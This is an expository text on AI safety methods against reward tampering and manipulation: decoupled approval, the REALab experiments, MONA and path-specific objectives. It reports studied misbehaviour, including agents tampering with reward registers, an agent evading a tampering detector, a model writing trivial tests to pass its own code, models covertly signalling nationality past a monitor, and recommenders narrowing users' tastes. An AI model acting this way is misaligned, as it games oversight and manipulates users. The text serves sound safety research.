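| Training | Average rating of honest advice | Average rating of flattery |
|---|---|---|
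| Ordinary | 1 | 3 |
| Decoupled, flattery raises every rating | $1 + 3p$ | $3p$ |
| Decoupled, flattery raises only ratings of flattery | 1 | $3p$ |

In the middle row, honest advice is ahead by 1 at every value of $p$, so the assistant learns to be honest even if it starts out flattering nearly all the time.

It does so even though honesty lowers its ratings. An assistant that always flatters gets an average rating of 3, because a flattered user gives 0 + 3 to the idea of flattery, while one that is always honest gets 1. If a modeller draws a causal influence diagram with the choice of policy as the decision and the observed ratings as the utility, a path runs from the policy through the user's mood to the ratings, so the diagram still contains an instrumental control incentive on her mood. The proof concerns learning updates in the corrupt feedback model, and it shows that these updates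 do not teach the assistant to raise its ratings through that path. As with refitted user models, a company could still undo the benefit by keeping whichever of several assistants gets the best average rating.

### Why Uesato and colleagues analyse the algorithm

Most earlier researchers on tampering started from a utility function and asked what a system that maximized it would do. Uesato and colleagues start from the code, because it can be hard to tell which function a learning algorithm maximizes, if any. Practical systems often combine several loss functions, train on auxiliary tasks or use optimizers that work on different timescales.

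They found an example when they applied decoupling to Q-learning. In a small test, one action had a true approval of 1, while the other had a true approval of 0 but added 10 to the next rating, whatever the query was. The system still sampled its action and query independently, but it usually came to prefer the corrupting action.

The cause was *confounding*, in which two things go together because a third affects both. The action and the query are independent given the current policy, but the policy changes during training. While the policy makes the corrupting action likely, the system often takes that action and often queries it. Most ratings of the corrupting action therefore come from periods when ratings are inflated, and the system's running estimate of that action's value ends up too high. Uesato and colleagues corrected this by making each update larger in proportion to how unlikely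 the query was. With the correction, the system favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

The feedback was the same with and without the correction, so an analysis of the objective alone would not have revealed the difference. For the corrected version, there is a proof that, with finitely many states and actions, the gaps between the learned values converge to the gaps in true approval.

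### When influence changes some ratings more than others

In the last row of the flattery table, training makes flattery more common if $3p$ exceeds 1, meaning that the assistant already flatters more than a third of the time. Below that threshold, training makes flattery rarer, so the outcome depends on how often the assistant flatters at the start. A stronger effect lowers the threshold. If flattery added 30 to the ratings of flattery, the threshold would be one time in thirty.

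This case breaks the assumption of query-independence, which Uesato and colleagues say is too strong for many real settings. They call such actions *self-aggrandizing* because the actions raise the ratings of queries about themselves. They suspect that decoupling still works if the system rarely takes these actions, which fits the threshold in the example, but they leave a proof to future work.

The assumption is particularly doubtful when the system influences a person's preferences. Someone in a good mood may well rate everything a little higher, and the proof covers that case. But someone whose preferences have changed rates some things higher relative to others, so the guarantee no longer applies. If a recommender narrows a user's tastes, for example, she will give higher ratings to items that fit those tastes and perhaps lower ratings to everything else.

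Decoupling still gives some protection in such cases. The person rates each query in the state the independently sampled action left her in, so that action is a kind of baseline. An item that narrows her tastes gets inflated ratings only as often as the recommender already narrows them, whereas in ordinary training it would get them every time.

### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe in *REALab* (2020). The agent's feedback passes through physical objects in that world. A *register* consists of two blocks, and the distance between them encodes the number the agent receives. The agent can change that number by pushing or throwing a block.

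In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the number in the register ever differs from the intended feedback by more than 10. The return in the table is the true value of the apples collected.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
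| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate shows how often tampering happened by accident. Training with decoupled policy gradients resulted in the same rate.

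Plain approval agents, without decoupling, already achieved most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. They were myopic, so they had no reason to seek out a register, and they tampered when one happened to be on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The comparison with standard reinforcement learning is uneven, though, because the approval ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so the approval agents were in effect learning from an expert.

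Uesato and colleagues trained a second neural network to detect tampering. It penalized the agent for suspected tampering and ended the episode if its confidence exceeded 50%. It detected every episode in which a standard agent it had not seen before tampered. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

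These results are averages over only two training runs per agent, with 5,000 test episodes. The two runs gave similar results for most agents, but tampering rates for standard reinforcement learning varied by 20% across three runs.

The test was probably also easier than learning from people. *REALab* acknowledges that its registers are less closely tied to the task than human interaction is in the real world. An agent can collect apples without going near a block, whereas an assistant's advice to a user necessarily affects the person who will rate it.

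REALab also resets everything at the start of each episode. Rohin Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter that in many realistic cases nobody could reset the feedback after tampering. Decoupling only stops training from reinforcing a tampering action that the agent has already tried. That may be enough if each tampering action does little damage, but not if even one is unacceptable.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

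The plain approval agents in REALab anticipated a method that researchers at Google DeepMind later developed for language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine myopic optimization with *non-myopic approval*, which is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. The system chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. It can pursue long-term plans, but only because the overseer rewards steps that seem useful, and not because training passes later rewards back to earlier actions.

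MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score through several steps that would not have worked separately. For example, a system might narrow a user's tastes with one item in order to exploit them with the next. The argument for MONA uses a causal influence diagram, unlike the proof for decoupled approval. Farquhar and colleagues apply the criterion from *Agent Incentives* and find that the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the immediate result of an action and on the two rewards for it, but not on any later state or reward. The system can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. MONA also doesn't help with *sycophancy*, in which a chatbot tells a user what she wants to hear, because that takes only one step.

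Farquhar and colleagues also observe that the recommender in *Agent Incentives* that maximizes predicted clicks is a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two language-model settings, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for a later step could influence what the system learned to do in earlier steps.

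In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the system learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The system trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on tests it had not seen. Both results held across ten training runs.

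In the second setting, the same model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. Over five runs, ordinary training produced systems that scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to signal nationality covertly through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA systems scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to their decisions.

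In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. It is supposed to push in one box, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. Using data that Farquhar and colleagues released, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent hacked its reward in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA, it did so in none and did what its designers intended in 99.9% of cases.

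These settings make the reward hack easy to find and measure, and two of them last only two steps. The results are good evidence that myopic training removes the kind of plan it is supposed to remove, but they don't show how well it would work on a long, open-ended task.

### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a form of approval they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. In the loan setting, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The system being trained could no longer coordinate its summaries with its own later decisions. It still learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, because the frozen model responded to the tone.

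A person could be in the same position as the frozen model. If a system's approval depends on what a user does after hearing its advice, the system gains by influencing her, even if its own training is myopic. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out. In their safest option, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. They expect it will often be better to predict how useful the action would be if the system continues the task, since judging a plan is easier than carrying it out.

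A more accurate forecast is not always safer. In the two-click example, approval that accurately forecasts the second click adds 0.6 to the varied item's 0.6 and 0.8 to the narrowing item's 0.5. The narrowing item then scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2, as it did under ordinary training. If the overseer gives no credit for clicks that come from narrower tastes, approval adds 0.6 to each item, and the varied item scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1.

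The tutoring system has the same graph and numbers as the recommender, but its overseer could decide the other way and give the hard exercise credit for what the pupil learns from it. Approval can therefore distinguish the tutor from the recommender, because it depends on someone's judgement about which changes to a person are welcome.

### What MONA costs

A system trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value no overseer recognizes in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would have been unlikely to produce that move. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because reward hacking was still easy enough to detect and fix.

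In theory, how much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. If the approval equals the true future value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds an equally good policy. If the approval is based on the value of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Neither result covers an overseer who makes mistakes.

Designers can recover some performance by letting the system optimize over a few steps instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, agents with very short horizons sometimes failed at the task, those with somewhat longer horizons did it properly, and those with the longest horizons blocked the camera. Agents needed longer horizons to do well when approval was noisier. Designers usually won't know in advance how many steps a harmful strategy needs.

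Heath tested approval from a learned model. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot, mostly with one run per configuration and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath suggests that the agents may not have trained for long enough, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

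MONA also does not guarantee that a system will avoid multi-step hacks. In their post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah mention two ways it could fail. Each step towards a harmful result might look like the best option at the time, or the system might have acquired goals of its own and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. Training would not reward the second behaviour, but it might not prevent it either.

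### What the approver has to know

Decoupled approval and MONA both rely on someone who can foresee the consequences of an action. Uesato and colleagues assume in their proofs that the approval is accurate, and they used a neural network to supply it in their experiments. They expect people to find it harder to give approval when it is decoupled, because a person has to judge an action that the AI did not take and imagine its consequences.

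However, the approver doesn't need to be able to detect tampering. Shah gives the example of an assistant that could overwrite the file that stores its user's satisfaction ratings. When the assistant asks about doing this, the user only has to see that rewriting a file won't help her, not that it would corrupt the training.

This is less reassuring when the possible harm is to the user's own mind. In the flattery example, the user gives flattery an approval of 0 when she considers it as a proposal. Many people would do the same, but some enjoy flattery and would approve of it, and others wouldn't recognize it from a description. If her true approval of flattery is higher than her approval of honest advice, decoupled approval will teach the assistant to flatter her.

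The system must also not have influenced the approver already. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her diet, would have disapproved of this at first but later endorsed it. The corrupt feedback model can represent her new opinion in two ways. If a modeller treats it as corruption, it changes her ratings of some actions more than others, and the proof doesn't apply. The modeller can also count it as her true approval in her new state, since $\delta(s, k)$ depends on $s$. The proof then applies, but it protects the opinion that the assistant gave her.

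Myopic training reduces the problem, because a system that gains nothing from later ratings has no incentive to influence how the user will give them. It can still change her as a side effect, and her later approval will then reflect the change. A designer could instead get ratings from someone the system never talks to, but that person would have to know what is good for Alice. Heath expects this difficulty with recommenders, where approval would have to capture "genuine user value" and not just engagement.

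## Path-specific objectives, which ignore gains made through the person's state

An overseer can refuse to credit a recommender for clicks that come from narrowing a user's tastes, but has to make that judgement for every action. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) instead build this restriction into the objective. The designer chooses a part of the world that the system should not use as a means to reward, such as the user's preferences. The system then scores each action as if that part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective* because it counts only the utility that an action produces along chosen causal paths.

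### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example, because there may be no defensible way to rank them and someone who sets out to change them can do damage.

Other things are also hard to reward. If a system can alter the computer that stores its reward function, a penalty for doing so is unenforceable, because the altered function may no longer include it. If a system trades an asset, rewarding it for moving the market price may be illegal. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law as it stands and ignores the political consequences.

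Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not protect that state. The recommender in the two-click example is rewarded only for clicks, but it still gets more of them by changing the user's tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide the state of a Markov decision process into two parts. The delicate state $Z_t$ might be the user's preferences, and the *robust state* $S_t$ is everything the system may use freely. In the full diagram, $Z_t$, $S_t$ and the system's action $A_t$ can each affect $Z_{t+1}$ and $S_{t+1}$, and the reward can depend on both kinds of state.

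### The objective

The objective uses the *path-specific effect*, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. An analyst chooses a default action $\bar{a}$ and a set of arrows in the diagram, then switches the action from $\bar{a}$ to $a$. The change spreads only along the chosen arrows, while every other arrow keeps transmitting the value it would have transmitted under $\bar{a}$.

Farquhar and colleagues choose every arrow except those that lead from actions and robust states into later delicate states. Apart from a constant, the score of action $a$ is then the expected value of

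$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\, a},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$ is the course that the delicate state would take after $\bar{a}$. As in the lecture example, the calculation takes two passes:

1. Work out how the delicate state would develop if the system took the default action.
2. Go back and take action $a$ instead. Force the delicate state to follow the course from the first pass, let everything else respond to $a$, and add up the rewards.

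Suppose the default in the two-click example is the varied item, which leaves the user's tastes broad. The narrowing item then scores 0.5 for the first click and 0.6 for the second, or 1.1 in total, while the varied item scores 1.2. The objective leaves out the 0.2 clicks that the narrowing item gains through the user's tastes. Those clicks are a *natural indirect effect*, Pearl's term for the part of a decision's effect that passes through a given variable. Everitt and colleagues identify the instrumental control incentive with this effect.

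A recommender with this objective has no incentive to keep the user's tastes as they are. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) stress that having no incentive to change someone's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people also change their preferences in response to good arguments or evidence.

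### Why the edited diagram admits no incentive

The proof that this objective removes the control incentive is short:

1. Start from the action $A_t$ and delete every arrow from an action or a robust state into a later delicate state.
2. The only remaining causes of each later delicate state are earlier delicate states and chance. No directed path leads from $A_t$ to any of them.
3. An instrumental control incentive requires a directed path from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. The edited diagram therefore admits no such incentive on the delicate state.
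4. Wherever a variable used to depend on the actual delicate state, it now depends on $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$. The ordinary utility of an action in this edited model equals its path-specific utility in the original one, up to the constant.

A trained system that is optimal for the path-specific objective behaves as an ordinary maximizer would in the edited model, so the edited diagram shows its incentives. Posts still change users in the real world, but the objective does not reward the system for what follows from that change.

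The graphical criterion covers a single decision, so Farquhar and colleagues hold the system's later policy fixed while they evaluate each action.

### Three ways to choose the baseline

The system needs an estimate of how the delicate state would develop by default. The estimate must not depend on anything the action affects, because that dependence would restore the deleted path. It also must not depend on the system's current policy, because the standard proofs that training converges would then no longer apply.

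| Baseline | Where the delicate state comes from | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | A simulation of what would happen under some default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system well |
| Natural drift | A rule for how the state tends to change by itself | The designer knows how it usually changes |
| Frozen value | Its value now | The designer can record it and expects little change |

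Suppose a system plans two years of reading for a seven-year-old. If the designer froze her tastes at their current value, the system would judge every book by what she likes at seven, even the books she will read at nine. To allow for natural drift, the designer could estimate her later tastes from how children's tastes usually change between those ages. With a trusted policy, the designer would simulate the tastes she would have at nine if, for example, a good librarian had chosen her books.

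Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled of the three options and regard the other two as heuristics, though someone still has to decide which policy to trust.

### Barging past a person

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The ice cream will melt if the agent takes the long route. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river, and the agent can push the person in.

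| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. A designer who anticipated this could subtract 11 for barging, which would bring the total to −1. That works here because the harm is obvious and easy to penalize, but path-specific objectives are meant for harms that are less obvious or harder to penalize.

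If we treat the person's position as the delicate state and fix it at its present value, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person will still be on the path. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the present value is "in the river", and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. They argue that this flexibility is often desirable, because refusing the short way would not undo the accident.

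The example has no action for pulling the person out, but if it had one, the objective would give the agent no reason to use it. Similarly, a recommender that accidentally narrowed a user's tastes would cater to the narrower tastes and not try to broaden them again.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues built the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network picks an article for her, and she may click on it. Each type of user has its own interests and its own loyalty, which determines how often users of that type visit. Good recommendations increase loyalty. By assumption, users also become more interested in the topics the recommender shows them.

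Each recommender learns only to predict the current click, so its own training doesn't reward it for changing users. Krueger and colleagues say the incentive to change them is *present*, because more predictable users would improve the recommender's accuracy, but *hidden* from the learner. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Because this process compares learners after several steps, it can favour those whose earlier choices made their users more predictable.

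The first test for this effect was a simple game. An agent plays repeatedly against its own previous move, and defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. Agents from population-based training often cooperated, giving up reward now for reward later, even though each agent's learning rule did not count future reward.

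In the news simulation, with 20 recommenders and 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy but also changed users' interests faster and further. The visitors typically ended up all of one type within a few hundred steps. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only among those that were right more than 60% of the time. The risk from a company keeping whichever version of a recommender scores best has therefore been demonstrated, but only in a simulation designed so that interests shift.

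Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any changes a learner makes to its users affect another learner instead. In the simple game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations with frequent copying, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It did not work well in the news simulation.

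Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation with 10 user types, 10 article types and 20 recommenders, for 2,000 steps, and averaged over 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty by giving good service. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders to copy, and tried all three baselines:

- For the trusted policy, they simulated how interests would have developed under random recommendations.
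- For natural drift, they assumed that each user's favourite topic would become slightly more of a favourite at every step.
- For the frozen value, they used the interests that users had at the start.

All three reduced the drift in users' interests by the end of training, without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably affecting loyalty. The trusted policy did slightly better than the others. None added more than 15% to the training time. Context swapping slowed learning at first and so reduced drift, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and the drift larger than before.

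None of the three stopped the drift. Even recommendations chosen at random changed users' interests somewhat, because every article makes its topic more attractive. An accurate recommender shows the same topics more often and so causes more drift, whether or not it gains from the drift.

### Stability

The two-click example shows the same limit. Suppose the narrowing item gets the first click with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. With the user's tastes held broad, it scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, compared with 1.2 for the varied item. A system with the path-specific objective therefore chooses the narrowing item, which narrows the user's tastes. This change is a side effect of showing her something popular, since the system has no control incentive on her tastes.

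Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They also distinguish safety from security in software. A program that makes users type a folder's name before deleting the folder prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. A path-specific objective suits a state that is safe from accidents but not secure against attack.

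They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. But they add that this stability could fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given her present view of the world, is also the content that would radicalize her. A recommender optimized only to interest her would then radicalize her as reliably as one optimized to radicalize her.

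Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, although one example of harm proves that it is unstable. Carey leaves open the question of when people's opinions are robust enough to unintentional influence. Stability also depends on the options available to the system. Koen Holtman, who has designed similar agents, points out that if every available post changes the user's opinion, that opinion will change whichever posts the system shows.

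### Steering a state without an incentive

A learned predictor can make the problem worse. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a system can still systematically influence a state after its designers remove the control incentive, if that state is correlated with something else the system uses.

Their example is a mobile game that matches new players with opponents and earns money from selling weapons. If a new player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, the player may conclude that the weapon made the difference and buy one. To prevent this, the designers predict purchases as if the player still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

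In the first version of the example, the opponent has either a plain longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns the same thing about fighting from both. If the system holds the player's rankings at their original values, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy one.

In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. It is again no better than the longsword, but a player has to use it differently, and someone who loses to a mace starts learning how to fight with one. The system now sees only two kinds of case:

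| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Player's ranking of weapons | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword fighting | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace fighting | Mace overrated | Mace |

The objective depends on a third case, in which the player learns mace fighting but does not overrate the mace. The system has no data on that case. Its data fit two explanations equally well: players buy the mace because they overrate it, or because they have learned to use it. If its model uses the second explanation, holding the rankings fixed does not change its predictions, so it keeps matching new players with mace-wielders and those players still come to overrate the mace.

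More data may not solve the problem. Armstrong and Gorman imagine that the third case does occur, but only with a few artists who ignore the weapons' power and buy the mace for its looks. The system would then use those artists' behavior to decide how to treat every player.

Everitt replied that the lack of a control incentive never ruled out side effects. Armstrong answered that this one is more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the player. The example supports Armstrong, because the system picks the manipulative match every time. Evidence that players' judgement survives random matches would therefore not be reassuring. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such correlations can make a state unstable.

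Holtman proposed holding the player's knowledge at its original value, as with the rankings. This would fix the problem in the example. But each additional variable that designers hold fixed removes another legitimate way for the system to do its job, and Holtman notes that if they fixed enough variables, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

### What experiments cannot show

Armstrong and Gorman's missing case is one instance of a general difficulty. Computing a path-specific objective requires knowing what would happen if the robust state responded to one action while the delicate state responded to another. Experiments can show this for effects that take a single step, but generally not for longer ones.

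Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that the effect cannot be identified by experiment if some variable responds to the action and then affects the outcome in two ways, one that the analyst counts and one that the analyst leaves out. The robust state one step after the action is such a variable. It affects later rewards both directly and through the later delicate state, and the analyst counts only the direct effect. The calculation therefore needs the robust state to have two values at once, one for each action.

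A small example shows why no experiment can help. Suppose half of all users finish the first item, whether it is the narrowing item or the varied one. Finishing it leaves a user craving more, and she clicks on the second item only if she finished the first and craves more. The craving is the delicate state, and the varied item is the default. To score the narrowing item, the designer needs to know how many users would finish it and would also have finished the varied item if shown that instead.

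If the same half of the users finish whatever they see, the answer is half. If half the users finish only varied items and the other half finish only narrowing ones, the answer is zero. Each user sees only one first item, so the two populations produce identical data. Even an experimenter who could switch cravings on and off would get the same results from both. The answer can decide which item the system shows. If the first click has probability 0.7 for the narrowing item and 0.6 for the varied one, the narrowing item scores 1.2 in the first population and 0.7 in the second, while the varied item scores 1.1 in both.

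The missing information has to come from assumptions, which a designer can build into a simulator. The simulator must be able to run the same user, with the same chance events, through both the default action and the alternative. It needs rules for how her delicate state develops and how she behaves when that state does not match what she has just experienced. Philip Dawid's objection to structural functions applies to these rules, since a modeller may have no basis for choosing them.

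The designer must also be able to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when that state is a person's beliefs. Carey cites later work in which Carroll and others infer hypothetical clicks from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour over long sequences, under assumptions that Carey considers natural. Carey also notes that some impact measures avoid the difficulty. An experimenter can measure how tastes are distributed across users under two policies and penalize the difference between the distributions, without knowing what would have happened to any particular user.

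The edited diagram has no control incentive even if the simulator is poor, because the simulator's estimate of the delicate state still does not depend on the action. But a poor simulator gives the system wrong scores, and as the mace example shows, these can favour the same actions as before.

### Rewarding what the user would have asked for

The same idea can protect the process by which a system learns its goal. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper on reward tampering describes a *counterfactual reward function*, the one the user would have given the system if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. The system predicts that function and uses it to score what actually happens.

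In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. A system that has learned how the user gives corrections can predict that the user would have told it to gather diamonds if it had followed that policy. It therefore gathers diamonds, and it gains nothing by avoiding the user or changing its own reward parameters.

This is one way to make learning *uninfluenceable*. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines learning as uninfluenceable if the reward function the system infers depends only on facts its actions can't affect. A weaker property, *unriggability*, requires only that the system's actions make no difference to what it learns on average. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer pop or jazz, and the system can arrange to record the opposite of her answer. Either way, it records "pop"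 half the time, so its learning is unriggable, but if it reverses her answer, it always records the wrong preference.

If learning is riggable, a system may choose an action that is worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose it earns 8 points if it learns that the user likes pop and 4 if it learns that she likes jazz. If both are equally likely, it expects 6 points on average. Another action lowers either score by a point but guarantees that she answers "pop". The system takes that action because it then earns 7 points, which is more than 6.

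An uninfluenceable system can still gain by extracting information from the user. It has incomplete information about what she would have said under the safe policy, and her actual feedback is evidence about that. A path therefore runs from the system's action through her actual feedback to its later, better-informed actions, and then to reward. Everitt and colleagues show that, under the private, uninformative and state-based assumptions, this is the system's only reason to influence the feedback. This is usually welcome because it leads the system to seek information about what she wants, but they warn that the system might also interrogate her by force.

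Unlike a system that ignores changes to its goal, a system of this kind can plan for them without resisting them. However, it may disregard a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose an assistant's advice leads Alice to see a doctor, who tells her to avoid salt. If she would not have seen the doctor under the safe policy, the assistant may keep scoring her meals by her earlier preferences.

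The other uninfluenceable design treats the user's true preferences as a fixed unknown and her feedback as evidence about them. The designer must specify how her feedback depends on her preferences, and the system can't check this from experience because it never observes her preferences. Designers often assume that she acts more or less rationally to get what she wants, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback from someone the system has manipulated.

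Armstrong, Leike and colleagues acknowledge that uninfluenceable learning requires designers to decide a lot in advance. Even a system that learns by asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent".

### One scheme or several

Farquhar and colleagues claim that their framework unifies and generalizes most of these proposals. On their account, each proposal protects some delicate state by replacing its actual value with a baseline, and they differ mainly in which baseline they use:

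| Proposal | Delicate state | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model of the user | Her preferences | Frozen value |
| Current-reward optimization | The reward function | Frozen value |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function | A safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces ratings | Another sample from the system's own policy |
| Context swapping | The users' interests | Users whom other learners have influenced |

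The claim can be tested on examples where the proposals should agree with a path-specific objective if they are special cases of it.

The frozen user model gives the same scores as a path-specific objective in the original two-click example, but not when narrow tastes can also keep the user for a third item. The frozen model then includes the extra clicks in the narrowing item's score, which rises to 1.4. A path-specific objective calculates whether she stays as if her tastes were still broad, so the item's score remains 1.1. The two agree only when the user's preferences affect nothing but the reward, which is the private assumption. In the three-item case, Farquhar and colleagues' framework is therefore an improvement and not just a new description.

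Current-reward optimization fits the path-specific scheme only if the agent ignores future changes to its reward function. An agent that plans around those changes still has an incentive to preserve its reward function, an incentive that the edited diagram excludes.

Counterfactual reward functions also match path-specific objectives imperfectly. They give the system an incentive to make the user's actual feedback more informative, which is an instrumental control incentive on that feedback. If the designer counts the feedback as part of the delicate state, a path-specific objective removes this incentive, along with any benefit from asking the user questions.

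Decoupled approval departs furthest from the scheme because its baseline is the system's own policy, whereas Farquhar and colleagues say that a baseline should not depend on the current policy. In the flattery example, when flattery raises only the ratings of flattery, what the assistant learns depends on how often it already flatters. If the baseline were a trusted policy that never flatters, honest advice would score 1 and flattery 0, regardless of how the assistant behaved at the start. However, decoupled approval needs no simulator, because the user is actually in the baseline state when she gives her rating.

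Context swapping, which moves learners between users, is a related but weaker method. Learners eventually return to the same users, so the incentive shrinks but doesn't disappear. Other learners also keep changing the users, who are then no longer a good guide to what would have happened to the original ones.

Everitt and colleagues group the designs differently. Some evaluate the future with the current version of a variable, as current-reward optimization does. Others make the reward depend on a latent variable outside the system's influence, such as the user's true preferences or what she would have said. Systems of the first kind must handle a goal that changes over time, while latent variables are harder to specify and require more computation. This grouping covers the design that treats preferences as a fixed unknown, which fits awkwardly into a scheme of baselines because it has no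 default action.

Each proposal stops the system from raising its score by influencing some chosen variable, though the proposals don't share a single formula. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each also needs that variable to be stable, an assumption the earlier papers had not acknowledged.

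## People whose preferences change for ordinary reasons

A path-specific objective needs a baseline for how a person would have changed without the system's action. Designers don't need this baseline if they assume that the person's true preferences never change and have the system try to discover them. Everitt and colleagues call this *direct learning*. The best-known version is the *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows. Early experiments had at most about ten possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about $10^{400}$.

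### Preferences as a fixed unknown

Here is a diagram of a music assistant that asks its user a question and then chooses a playlist:

```
                 (true preferences) ---------------------------.
                         |                                     |
                         v                                     v
 [question] -----> (user's answer) .....> [playlist] -----> <reward>
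```

The assistant can influence what the user says, but her answer affects the reward only through the playlist, which the assistant chooses. So the assistant gains from influencing her answer only if doing so helps it choose a better playlist.

Suppose the assistant scores 1 for playing the genre she truly prefers and 0 otherwise, and that pop and jazz are equally likely. If it doesn't ask her, its expected score is 0.5. A casual question that she answers correctly 80% of the time raises this to 0.8, and a careful one that she answers correctly 95% of the time raises it to 0.95. If the assistant pressed her to say "pop" whichever genre she preferred, her answer would contain no information about her preference, and the expected score would return to 0.5.

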